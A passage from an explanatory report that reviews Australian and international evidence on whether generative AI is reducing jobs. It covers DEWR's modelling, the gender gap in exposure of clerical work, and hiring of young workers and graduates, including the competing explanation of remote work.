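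DEWR could estimate a separate change in trend for each fifth of occupations instead of a single slope. This would show whether the break came from the top of the scale, the bottom or both.

### Are DEWR's reasons for preferring its own model good ones?

DEWR prefers JSA's scores because they fit Australian occupations without conversion, focus on automation and are not limited to one company's AI. These are good reasons that don't depend on the result. But weaknesses in the other two measures don't make JSA's scores accurate, and DEWR warns against trusting a measure because it gives a significant result.

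Poisson regression is also a sound choice, since the alternative that DEWR tested has serious flaws. Using 2015 as the starting year appears harmless. The economists tried starting years from 1987 to 2020 and never found a significant earlier trend, and the result holds with data from 2010.

Clustering by both occupation and quarter is standard practice, but DEWR's case for it is weaker here. The department recognises that 13 later quarters may be too few, and its resampling points to a larger margin of error than the main model does. Putting the version clustered only by occupation first would have been more cautious. The estimate would still have been about 2%, but DEWR could not have called it significant at the usual level.

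DEWR says it will have more confidence in the result if future updates also find a significant negative relationship using other exposure measures. Such findings would help most if the new measures focused on automation, reflected what current AI can do and did not depend on one company's users. But agreement between measures would not rule out interest rates, remote work or the care sector as causes, because any sensible measure will score office jobs high and care jobs low. Separating AI from these other causes will probably require data on which employers have adopted it, so that researchers can compare similar jobs in firms that do and don't use AI.

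## Are women's jobs more at risk than men's?

In Australia and most other countries with data, women's jobs are more exposed than men's to AI that could replace workers, mainly because women do most clerical work. It is much less clear whether women are losing more jobs to AI than men are. Only a few studies have tracked employment in exposed occupations separately for women and men. Their results differ, and none shows that AI caused the changes in employment.

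### Clerical work accounts for much of the gap

Women's average automation score (0.41) is higher than men's (0.34) because women and men tend to work in different occupations, a pattern economists call occupational segregation. JSA scored occupations rather than people, so the jobs they hold account for the entire difference.

In August 2026, the Australian researchers Leonora Risse and Elise Stephenson used JSA's scores to compare the two ends of the ranking. Their article first appeared in The Conversation, where academics write for the public, and the finance site Switzer republished it as *Three charts that show how female-dominated jobs are actually the most exposed*. This is how the occupations divide:

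| Type of occupation | 20 most exposed | 20 least exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Female-dominated | 15 | 3 |
| Gender-balanced | 4 | 0 |
| Male-dominated | 1 | 17 |

The 20 most exposed occupations include secretaries, receptionists, bookkeepers and payroll clerks. In five of the 20, at least 80% of workers are women, and only one, financial dealers, is male-dominated. Most of the least exposed occupations involve physical work.

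Counting occupations can be misleading because it gives small and large ones equal weight, but clerical and administrative work also employs many people. According to Risse and Stephenson, it is more than 70% female and provides almost one in five women's jobs. Since women are just under half of all workers, these figures mean it provides at most about 8% of men's jobs.

This concentration also explains the wide gap at the top of the scale, where JSA places about 7% of women but only 1% of men. Most workers in these jobs are women.

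### Does care work protect women?

A common objection is that women also do most care work, which is hard to automate. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine, described caring jobs such as nursing, teaching, child care and aged care as the least likely to be automated.

This argument works well for carers but less well for women in general. Aged and disabled carers and child carers are in DEWR's least-exposed fifth, but so are electricians and truck drivers. Men hold about 70% of the jobs in that group. Only about 12% of women work there, while about 32% work in the most-exposed fifth. Nurses and school teachers are in the middle group.

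Care work has been growing quickly, so women's total employment could keep rising even if clerical jobs disappeared. But many former clerks could still be out of work if they can't move into care jobs. A 58-year-old payroll clerk, for example, may not have the qualifications for aged care or be able to do the lifting it involves.

### Are employers advertising fewer of these jobs?

Risse and Stephenson also looked at JSA's data on online job advertisements. These are the approximate changes between June 2025 and June 2026:

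| Occupation | Change in advertisements |
|---|---|
| Personal assistants | −22% |
| Bookkeepers | −22% |
| General clerks | −9% |
| All occupations | −1.7% |
| Concreters | +5.5% |
| Electricians | +14.3% |

These figures are more recent than DEWR's, which end in February 2026, and they are what one would expect if AI were replacing office workers. But on their own they are weak evidence of an effect, because they only compare one month with another for a handful of occupations and can't show whether the fall is faster than it was before generative AI. In DEWR's model, advertisements for exposed occupations did not fall behind faster after ChatGPT's release.

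A fall in job advertisements also implies a much smaller fall in jobs. For example, a company with 100 bookkeepers might normally hire 15 a year to replace those who leave. If it cuts its hiring by 22%, it will hire about 12 and end the year with 97. Nobody loses a job, but three people who would have been hired have to look elsewhere.

### The pattern in other countries

The ILO's revised exposure scores show a similar gap around the world. Gmyrek and colleagues calculated the share of women and men who work in the highest of their four categories of exposure:

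| Region | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| World | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| High-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% |

The most exposed category covers 3.3% of workers worldwide. Combined with the figures in the first row, this implies that women hold roughly 39% of the world's jobs but about 56% of the most exposed ones.

The gap between women and men is larger in high-income countries because they have more office jobs. It is largest in Europe and Central Asia, where many women do clerical work and employers widely use digital technology, according to UN News (2025). Even in high-income countries, though, about 90% of women work outside the highest category.

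In March 2026, the ILO published a research brief on generative AI and gender. It used data from 84 countries, according to *Generative AI and Gender Inequality*, a summary on the Australian workplace safety site OHS Reps. Women were more exposed to generative AI than men in 88% of those countries. About 29% of female-dominated occupations were exposed, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. The highest levels of exposure applied to 16% of female-dominated occupations and 3% of male-dominated ones.

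These percentages are shares of occupations, not of workers, so they don't mean that 29% of women have exposed jobs. In some countries, including Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Philippines, more than 40% of women's employment is exposed.

Some accounts of the brief treat exposure as job loss. Women's Agenda reported that women were far more likely than men to lose jobs to generative AI in 88% of countries. *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, cites the ILO as predicting that female-dominated jobs are twice as likely to be replaced. The ILO did not measure how likely jobs are to be lost or replaced. It expects the most widespread effects to be on the quality of jobs rather than their number, including heavier workloads, closer monitoring and less autonomy.

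### Why some studies find no gap

*Algorithm and Eve*, a policy brief from the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), found instead that women and men had roughly the same overall exposure to AI. The brief used 2022 data from 21 European countries and the United States.

The OECD measured how much the abilities an occupation requires overlap with those of AI. Like the AIOE score, this measure does not distinguish between replacing a worker and helping one. Professionals and managers, many of whom are men, score highly. Women hold less than 35% of jobs as chief executives, IT professionals, and science and engineering professionals. These jobs raise men's average exposure, just as clerical jobs raise women's.

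A small invented economy shows how the choice of measure can create or remove a gap. Women work only as clerks and carers, men work only as engineers and drivers, and each occupation has the same number of workers:

| Occupation | Overlap with AI's abilities | Potential for AI to replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks (women) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Carers (women) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Engineers (men) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
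| Drivers (men) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Women's average** | **0.45** | **0.40** |
| **Men's average** | **0.45** | **0.20** |

Women and men are equally exposed on the first measure, but women are twice as exposed on the second, because AI is more likely to help the engineers than to replace them. JSA's averages follow a similar pattern, with a clear gap between women and men in automation scores but almost none in augmentation scores.

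The OECD's brief also qualifies its main finding by identifying clerical jobs, which are mostly held by women, as highly exposed and at particular risk from generative AI, especially for women without tertiary education. Average exposure can therefore be equal for men and women even with the large gender gap the ILO found in the most exposed jobs.

The answer also depends on the kind of AI. *AI and Women's Employment in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared two older measures across 16 European countries. On the measure from Felten and colleagues, which is based on the abilities that jobs require, women's share of employment was relatively high in occupations with medium to high exposure. The economist Michael Webb's measure compares the wording of AI patents with descriptions of occupations' tasks. On that measure, women held about three-quarters of the jobs in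 the least exposed tenth of the ranking and about a quarter in the most exposed tenth.

The patents covered tasks such as detecting cancer, identifying damage and spotting fraud. They date from before generative AI, so it isn't surprising that results based on them differ from those of a test of what a chatbot could do in an office. Cerquitelli (2026), in *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?*, found the same split within a single study. Exposure to large language models was higher in female-dominated occupations, while exposure to AI more broadly was higher in male-dominated ones.

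The risk shifts further towards men when robots and other machines are included. The OECD cites earlier research showing that men are more likely than women to hold jobs at high risk of automation from all technologies combined. Many of these men work as machine operators, drivers or labourers. Self-driving trucks, which JSA's scores do not cover, may threaten truck drivers' jobs even though chatbots pose little threat to them.

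These are the main measures side by side:

| Measure | What counts as exposure | Who is more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| JSA automation | Generative AI could do the task instead of a worker | Women |
| JSA augmentation | Generative AI could help a worker do the task | About equal |
| ILO, highest category | Generative AI could do a large part of the occupation's work | Women |
| OECD | AI's abilities overlap with those the occupation needs | About equal |
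| Webb | AI patents resemble the occupation's tasks | Men |
| All automation technologies | Any machine could do the work | Men |

The JSA automation and ILO measures are the most relevant to whether generative AI will replace workers, and women's jobs score higher than men's on both. The two measures are not fully independent, because JSA adapted its method from the ILO's. But clerical work ranks high on almost every measure of exposure to generative AI, and women do most of it.

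### Have women lost jobs in exposed occupations?

#### Europe before generative AI

Albanesi and colleagues also tested whether women's employment had changed in exposed occupations between 2011 and 2019. They divided each country's workforce by occupation and sector, and measured the women in each part as a share of employment. Moving up ten percentiles in the exposure ranking was associated with a rise in this share of 2.9% on the Felten measure and 2.2% on the Webb measure. (These are relative changes, so a rise of 2.9% would take a share of 1% to 1.029%.)

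The association was about twice as strong as the researchers had earlier found for women and men together. It was positive in almost every country and stronger where women's education had improved most relative to men's. It appeared on both measures, even though only one of them shows women in the more exposed jobs.

This is evidence that exposure to a new technology does not have to harm women's employment. Albanesi and colleagues also cite American research showing that an earlier technology, computerisation, hit women's routine jobs harder than men's, but that many women moved up into professional work as their education improved.

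The study is less reassuring about generative AI, partly because it ends three years before ChatGPT. Another reason is that the OECD found a similar pattern for 2012 to 2022 and doubted that AI was responsible. Women were moving into well-paid occupations that men had dominated, and these happened to be exposed to AI. Their share of chief executives, for example, rose from 25% to 32%. Such gains are weak evidence about the prospects of filing clerks.

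#### The United States since ChatGPT

The Pew analysis by Smith, which Adkins reported for Axios in October 2026, linked greater exposure to falling employment for women without a four-year degree, but not for women with one. The original study also gives the model's estimates of employment growth at each end of the exposure scale, for all levels of education together:

| Occupation's exposure | Men | Women |
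|---|---|---|
| Lowest (score of 0) | −4.9% | −0.1% |
| Highest (score of 3.5) | +17.8% | +0.5% |

Overall, then, women did not lose jobs in the most exposed occupations. The gap arose because men gained many more.

Pew also ranks occupations differently from JSA. Accountants (3.09), software developers (3.10) and financial managers (3.20) rank near the top of Pew's scale, while bank tellers (1.64) are around the middle, according to *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), a news report on the study. Secretaries and receptionists fall in the middle or upper part of the scale. Few women without degrees are likely to be accountants or software developers, so the decline for this group probably depends largely on how office and customer service jobs compare with less exposed work such as care.

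Home health aides, for example, score 1.14, half a point below bank tellers. Pew estimates a 9.5% decline per point for women with no more than a high school diploma, which implies that their employment as bank tellers would have grown about 5% less than their employment as home health aides.

Pew compared women's and men's job growth within the same occupations, so the overall gap isn't explained only by which occupations grew or shrank. This challenges DEWR's assumption that sex makes no difference once you know someone's occupation. But Pew's comparison starts in 2017–2019, so it includes the pandemic and several years of change before ChatGPT. Employers may also have begun asking for degrees for office jobs that used to require only a diploma. If graduates replaced retiring secretaries who had no degree, employment of women without degrees would fall even if AI had displaced nobody.

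#### Young women on American payrolls

Payroll records give a different answer from Pew's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reported results for workers aged 22 to 25 from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and the payroll company ADP. These are the annual rates of employment growth since late 2022:

| Exposure group | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
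| Least exposed | +1.3% | +2.7% | 1.4 points |
| Most exposed | −4.5% | −2.5% | 2.0 points |

Young women did worse than young men in both groups. If AI were harming women more than men in the same kinds of jobs, the gap should be much wider among the most exposed. It was only slightly wider, and the researchers concluded that the gap had no noticeable relationship with exposure.

They attributed the different relationship between AI exposure and employment for women and men mainly to occupation. About 44% of women in the data were in the most exposed of five groups, compared with 32% of men. This supports DEWR's view that any effect on women would come through their occupations. But occupation doesn't explain the whole gap, because young women fell behind even in jobs with little exposure to AI.

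The payroll and Pew results may differ because they cover different ages, periods and employers. The main payroll sample covers only full-time workers, according to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Seo and Chung argue that employers exposed to AI are more likely to cut part-time, fixed-term and low-paid jobs, in which women are over-represented. If they are right, this sample would miss part of the effect on women's jobs.

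Neither study has an Australian equivalent, and Australian results could differ from both. The American evidence is some reason to look closely at women without degrees, but it is too weak to show that they have lost jobs because of AI.

### Who would struggle to find another job?

Risk depends on how likely workers are to lose their jobs and on what happens to them if they do. A software developer with savings and many contacts may be back at work within weeks, while a receptionist near retirement in a small town may never find a comparable job.

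Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, tried to measure this difference. Their study, from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave 356 American occupations a score for adaptive capacity, meaning how well a displaced worker could find comparable work. The score combines four things:

- **Savings:** how much accessible money workers have after subtracting debts. People with savings can wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first offer.
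- **Age:** how many workers are 55 or older. After the 2008 financial crisis, displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44.
- **Location:** whether people in the occupation tend to live in densely populated areas, where there are more employers.
- **Skills:** how well their skills transfer to other occupations, especially growing ones.

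The researchers then compared these scores with exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues. The quarter of the workforce in the most exposed occupations, as they defined it, was 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, including software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million were in occupations in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. About 86% of this group, or roughly 5.2 million, were women, many of them office clerks, secretaries and receptionists.

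*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), the research paper behind the study, reports that more exposed occupations generally had higher adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.50. Clerical work is the main exception. A headline about "women and graduates" therefore combines two groups whose prospects may be very different. Many exposed graduates could probably find other work, while many women in clerical jobs would find it harder.

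The number of vulnerable workers is uncertain. Manning and Aguirre estimate 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, in one version of their paper, but 3.3 million, or 2.5%, in a version published as a book chapter. Clerical and administrative workers make up much of the group in both versions, so the finding about which jobs are at risk seems more reliable than the total.

The scores are also averages for whole occupations, so they hide differences between workers, such as how much two clerks have saved. A more serious problem is that the evidence behind the scores comes mostly from local job losses, such as when one employer closes and a payroll clerk can look for similar work at another company. If AI reduced demand for payroll clerks, bookkeepers and receptionists at the same time, they would all compete for fewer jobs, and even workers with good scores might struggle.

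The American numbers cannot simply be scaled down to Australia, where savings, local job markets and support for unemployed people are different. But measuring adaptive capacity could be useful there. DEWR's most-exposed fifth includes both software programmers and general clerks, and such a measure would help distinguish the people who need help from those who could manage a change of job.

### Do women use AI less?

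Women have generally used AI at work less than men have. In a 2022 OECD survey of finance and manufacturing companies that used AI, 41% of men and 29% of women worked with it in some way. The OECD also cites a Danish study in which women were 20 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT. The gap was still 17 points among people in the same workplace with similar tasks. The best explanation seemed to be that more women felt they needed training first.

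Seo and Chung argue that confidence is only part of the explanation. They say women also have less time to learn new tools, because they do more unpaid care, and are judged more harshly than men when they use AI. In one experiment they describe, British evaluators who saw identical CVs prepared with AI's help were twice as likely to question a woman's competence as a man's. Managers also encourage men more often than women to use AI.

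Using AI may not make a job safer. An employer that automates its invoicing may not need the accounting clerk, even if she is good at using AI. Women's lower use of AI is more likely to matter where it helps people do their jobs, because workers who use it well may get more done and be promoted first. Lower use could also keep women out of some of the new jobs that AI creates. Women made up about 30% of the world's AI workforce in 2022, according to the ILO, although jobs developing and maintaining AI are still a tiny share of employment.

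Women in the OECD's survey were also more likely than men to be very worried about losing their jobs within ten years. *Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* (Page, 2026) reports that 43% of Australian office workers surveyed by the Australian Services Union, whose workforce is mostly female, thought AI could make their jobs redundant in that time.

The gap in use may be closing, at least outside work. *The Gender Gap in AI*, a Pew report by Anderson and Park (2026), found that American men and women were equally likely to say they used chatbots, though men used them more often. The report drew on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, not just workers, so it does not show whether women have caught up in the workplace.

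## Are graduates and young workers already losing out?

Australia's national figures to February 2026 show no broad decline in the prospects of young people or new graduates. American studies have found young workers falling behind in occupations exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them, but researchers disagree about whether AI or remote work is the main cause. Australian payroll data shows some signs of the same pattern, most clearly in clerical jobs.

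### Two claims about graduates

A headline about graduates at risk can mean that people with degrees hold exposed jobs, or that new graduates can't find a first job. DEWR's figures on who works in exposed occupations are relevant only to the first claim, because they cover only employed graduates, of all ages.

If AI did the work of trainee accountants and made experienced accountants more productive, graduates as a group could do well while new graduates struggled. Global Government Forum reported both the makeup of exposed occupations and DEWR's argument that young people are especially easy to replace under its "most at risk" headline. But DEWR gave that argument as a reason to monitor young people, and its indicators mostly showed them doing well.

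### Why harm might appear first among the young

Employers usually cut hiring before they cut staff, so a slowdown tends to affect young people first, because they are more likely to be looking for their first job. DEWR also expects AI to replace book knowledge more easily than experience, because AI models learn mainly from written material. A new law graduate and a chatbot can both summarise a court decision, but an experienced solicitor also knows which arguments a particular client will accept.

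Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in American payroll records. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on formally taught knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on practical know-how. The entry-level result was no longer significant once they controlled for how many workers in each occupation had degrees, so it may reflect a weaker market for graduates in general.

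AI could also help beginners. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) cites research suggesting that it can make junior workers more capable and lower barriers to entry in many jobs. Employers might then hire more juniors, because each could do work that used to require someone more senior.

### What DEWR's indicators show

DEWR put the unemployment rate of graduates aged 20 to 24 at 5.4% in February 2026, lower than at any time in the five years before COVID-19. For everyone aged 15 to 24, the rate was 9.7%. Youth unemployment is always higher than overall unemployment, so the department also tracked the gaps between groups:

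| Indicator | Average before COVID-19 | November 2022 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth unemployment rate minus overall rate | 6.7 points | 4.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Young graduates' unemployment rate minus older graduates' | 3.5 points | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Young graduates in degree-level jobs | 50.4% | 51.1% | 52.2% |

The latest figures are for February 2026, except for degree-level jobs, which are for November 2025. "Older graduates" are those aged 25 and over.

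All three indicators look better than they did before the pandemic, but both unemployment gaps have widened since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Some widening was likely even without AI, because the labour market was unusually strong at the time and has weakened since.

Unemployment figures miss graduates who settle for other work, so it is useful to look at the share of young graduates in degree-level jobs. If more graduates were working in cafés because they couldn't find professional jobs, this share should fall, but it has risen slightly. The overall share could still hide problems in particular fields. Nursing and teaching are also degree-level jobs, so strong hiring in hospitals and schools could offset fewer openings in accounting.

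The minister's media release instead emphasised that employment of people aged 20 to 24 had grown slightly faster than employment of people aged 25 and over. DEWR acknowledges in a footnote that this partly reflects strong population growth at younger ages. When the young population grows, more young people are in work even if each person's chances of finding a job stay the same, so the unemployment rates are better evidence.

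#### The sign that has worsened

Young graduates have lower unemployment than young people without degrees, but the gap is now smaller than its typical range before the pandemic. It was similarly small in 2018 and 2020.

DEWR suggests that the business cycle may be responsible for the narrowing gap. A 23-year-old who has just left university usually has less work experience than one who started work at 18, and so may find it harder to get a job when employers become more selective. This is plausible, since the gap also narrowed in the earlier episodes without generative AI. But it would also narrow if AI were replacing junior office work. If the cause is cyclical, the graduates' advantage should return when hiring recovers.

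#### After February 2026

DEWR notes that the monthly youth unemployment rate rose in March and April 2026, after the period it studied. The labour market has weakened since then, with overall unemployment reaching 4.9% in October. DEWR cites earlier Australian research showing that the gap between youth and overall unemployment tends to widen when the economy slows. Young people are therefore probably worse off in late 2026 than the table suggests, but this alone would not show that AI was the cause.

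### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of harm comes from the American payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, split them into five groups and compared employment in November 2022 with employment in June 2026.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as in the others, there would have been about 110 young workers in them in 2026 for every 100 in 2022. There were about 89, or about 19% fewer. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

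Much of the coverage of this research, and DEWR's report, used an earlier figure of 13%, which came from a statistical model that adjusted for events affecting whole firms. A later version of the research gave 16%. The 19% comes from a simpler comparison without that adjustment, so it isn't directly comparable with the 13%. By the simpler measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025 and has grown by about four percentage points since then.

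The gap came from reduced hiring. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where AI mostly carries out tasks from those where it mostly helps people with them. Youth employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in automation, but did not clearly fall where AI mostly helped. The link with automation was weaker for each older age group. This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slowdown in office hiring would not obviously produce it.

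#### How much of the gap is due to AI?

The study does not establish that AI caused the gap, and its size depends on what the researchers allow for. These are the estimated differences in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25. They come from a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018:

| Allowing for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
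| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most, but it is hard to know whether to do so. If AI replaces knowledge taught at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. But if the pandemic disrupted students' education and left new graduates less prepared, the unadjusted estimate wrongly attributes that effect to AI. Education and AI exposure are also hard to separate because degree holders make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

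Jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic. From the peak in mid-2020, young workers' employment in these jobs fell by about 30 points relative to the least exposed jobs, but about 13 of those points only reversed the boom.

The ADP payroll sample probably overstates the national effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference in growth was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in a large government survey, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services. They differed most for education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people gaining ground in exposed jobs. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore stronger in private office work than across the whole economy.

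#### What other American data shows

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses government records that match workers to their employers. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, grouped by state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The finding is useful support because the records don't depend on one payroll company's clients. But hiring fell immediately after the release, before most firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot, so something else may have started the decline.

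Anthropic researchers Massenkoff and McCrory looked at how often people aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. The share starting a job in occupations with no recorded AI exposure held steady at about 2% a month. The share starting jobs in highly exposed occupations fell, averaging 14% less since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. This fall was barely statistically significant, and there was no similar fall for workers over 25.

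Unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations did not rise. But that measure leaves out people who have never worked, as do DEWR's figures on unemployment by previous job. Massenkoff and McCrory also note that people who were not hired into exposed jobs may have stayed in their current jobs, taken different ones or returned to study.

Young workers can also fall behind other groups without any fall in the number of jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used survey data to September 2026. In its main comparison, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was almost unchanged, while it grew by about 8% for people of the same age in other occupations and by about 9% for people aged 30 to 49 in the exposed ones. The share of all 22- to 25-year-olds with a job went from 72.3% in most of 2022 to 72.0% in the latest period.

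### Are graduates worse affected than other young people?

The American evidence does not single out graduates. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, ranked occupations by how much their exposure had increased as AI improved. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the average change in the number of young workers was:

| Workers | Quarter of occupations with the largest increase in exposure | Quarter with the smallest increase |
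|---|---|---|
| All workers under 30 | About −9% | About +3% |
| Young workers without a bachelor's degree | About −15% | About +2% |

The steeper fall among young people without degrees resembles Pew's results for women. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Employment fell in the most exposed of these jobs and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. In occupations where most workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with less difference between more and less exposed jobs.

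New graduates may face a weaker job market whether or not their occupation is exposed to AI. Young people without degrees, whom some headlines omit, seem to be affected mainly in exposed jobs such as reception and clerical work.

### Could remote work be the real cause?

A British study by Klein Teeselink found that firms more exposed to AI had reduced employment, mostly in junior positions. Lambert and Schindler argue that studies of AI exposure can mistake the effect of working from home for an effect of AI, because both affect largely the same occupations. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for both, while electricians and cleaners rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

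Remote work could make junior staff less attractive to employers. A new analyst in an office can ask colleagues for help and learn by watching them. Supervising and training that analyst over video takes more effort, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer to hire someone who already knows the job.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. They first estimated the effects of AI exposure and remote work separately, then put both into the same model. These are the changes in the junior share of new hires, in percentage points, for each standard deviation of exposure:

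| Type of exposure | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
|---|---|---|
| Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Generative AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |

Most of the apparent effect of AI disappeared once the model included remote work, while the effect of remote work changed little. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired a smaller share of junior staff than similar firms that had not. This strengthens the case for remote work as the explanation because it is based on what firms actually did. There was no equally broad data on which firms had adopted AI, so the effect of AI was not tested in the same way.

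Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, published a rough calculation that remote work could explain 64% of the rise in young American graduates' unemployment between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Much of that period came before AI was in wide use, so the calculation offers little evidence about the years since. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

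Brynjolfsson and colleagues disagree with Lambert and Schindler. In their payroll data, allowing for remote work reduced the gap only slightly, and AI exposure still predicted fewer junior hires when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. The two teams may disagree partly because they define junior workers differently. Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the position, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age.

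The timing does not settle whether remote work or AI is responsible. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. That favours remote work as the initial cause. But the payroll gap has kept widening into 2026, which is harder to explain by remote work because most of the shift to it had happened by 2023.

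The two explanations may also be connected. The economist David Deming argues in his newsletter, Forked Lightning, that remote work split junior jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks, which made them easier to hand to AI. If he is right, the effects of remote work and AI would be hard to separate even with better data. Remote work probably explains a good part of the early decline, but the evidence is not strong enough to rule out a growing effect of AI.

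### What has happened to entry-level hiring in Australia?

The hiring records used by Lambert and Schindler are less reassuring about Australia than DEWR's indicators. In each of the four countries, the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Entry-level hires fell by 14% to 29%, depending on the country, while senior hires rose. The records come mainly from LinkedIn profiles, so they may represent office workers better than other workers, even after weighting. They also can't show whether people who missed out on junior office jobs found other work.

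The best Australian evidence on AI comes from payroll records. *Kookaburras in the Coal Mine?* (Gross, 2026) linked the records that employers send to the tax office with occupations from the 2021 Census and data on firms. The payroll records cover almost all employees, so the study avoids the small samples that limit the Labour Force Survey.

Gross found no large disruption up to October 2025. Pay grew only slightly more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Hiring had fallen across the labour market since 2022, and somewhat more in exposed occupations. The hiring index was 0.91 points lower relative to 2022 for each extra 0.1 of exposure.

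This relationship was much steeper for younger workers. Hiring was weakest in clerical jobs such as payroll clerks, accounting clerks and keyboard operators, while software programmers did better. On this evidence, a young person without a degree who hopes to start in an office job may have more reason to worry than a computing graduate. That fits the American results for young people without degrees, although Gross did not report hiring by education.

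#### SEEK's job advertisements

The job site SEEK examined millions of Australian advertisements for knowledge-based occupations, which make up almost 40% of employment. Gupta (2026), in *The AI jobs debate has a twist*, a report for the business site Dynamic Business, gives the changes in the share of advertisements aimed at early-career workers in 2025:

| Occupation | Change in early-career share |
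|---|---|
| Electronics engineers | +3.0 points |
| Civil engineering professionals | +2.7 points |
| Advertising and marketing professionals | +1.2 points |
| Software and applications programmers | −0.3 points |
| Human resource professionals | −0.7 points |

SEEK found that the early-career share tended to rise where AI mostly helps workers and fall where it mostly does their tasks for them. The gains appeared larger than the losses. This matches the American finding that automation and assistance have different effects on young workers.

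The results need careful interpretation because programmers had the highest automation exposure of the occupations SEEK studied, but their early-career share hardly changed. Engineers could also be in demand for reasons unrelated to AI, such as construction projects.

The share of job advertisements aimed at early-career workers can rise even as the number of those jobs falls. Suppose employers advertise 1,000 engineering jobs in one year, 10% of them for early-career workers, and 700 in a later year, 12% of them for early-career workers. The share has risen, but the number of early-career openings has fallen from 100 to 84. This matters because job advertisements have fallen sharply across Australia since 2022.

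Government research on this is mixed. Jobs and Skills Australia concluded in 2025 that there was no clear evidence yet that AI was reducing entry-level roles. But ACS's *AI not causing mass layoffs in Australia, says govt* notes that earlier government research had found some employers hiring fewer entry-level workers. Both can be true if the employers cutting back are still a minority, or if they are doing so for reasons other than AI.

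### Could the national figures hide a hiring slowdown?

The Labour Force Survey is too small to track, say, receptionists aged 20 to 24, so DEWR had to judge young people's prospects from totals that combine exposed and unexposed jobs. Those totals could hide a modest effect from AI, and possibly a fairly large one if the people affected found other work.

About 20% of workers aged 15 to 24 are in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. If their employment there were 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, as in the American payroll data, total youth employment would be roughly 4% lower. If everyone affected were looking for work, the youth unemployment rate would be more than three percentage points higher. The rate rose by only about two points between November 2022 and February 2026, from all causes, so an effect that large, with everyone affected looking for work, is unlikely.

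But young people who can't get office jobs often take other work or stay at university. If most of them did, youth unemployment would hardly change. The share of graduates in degree-level jobs should show some of this, but only for people with degrees. A school leaver who would once have become a receptionist and now works at a checkout would not affect any of the indicators in DEWR's youth section.

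The figures can also be slow to show a change. The unemployment rate for young graduates is an average over four quarters, so the February 2026 figure still includes data from the middle of 2025. A sharp fall in graduate hiring at the start of 2026 would have had only a small effect on it.

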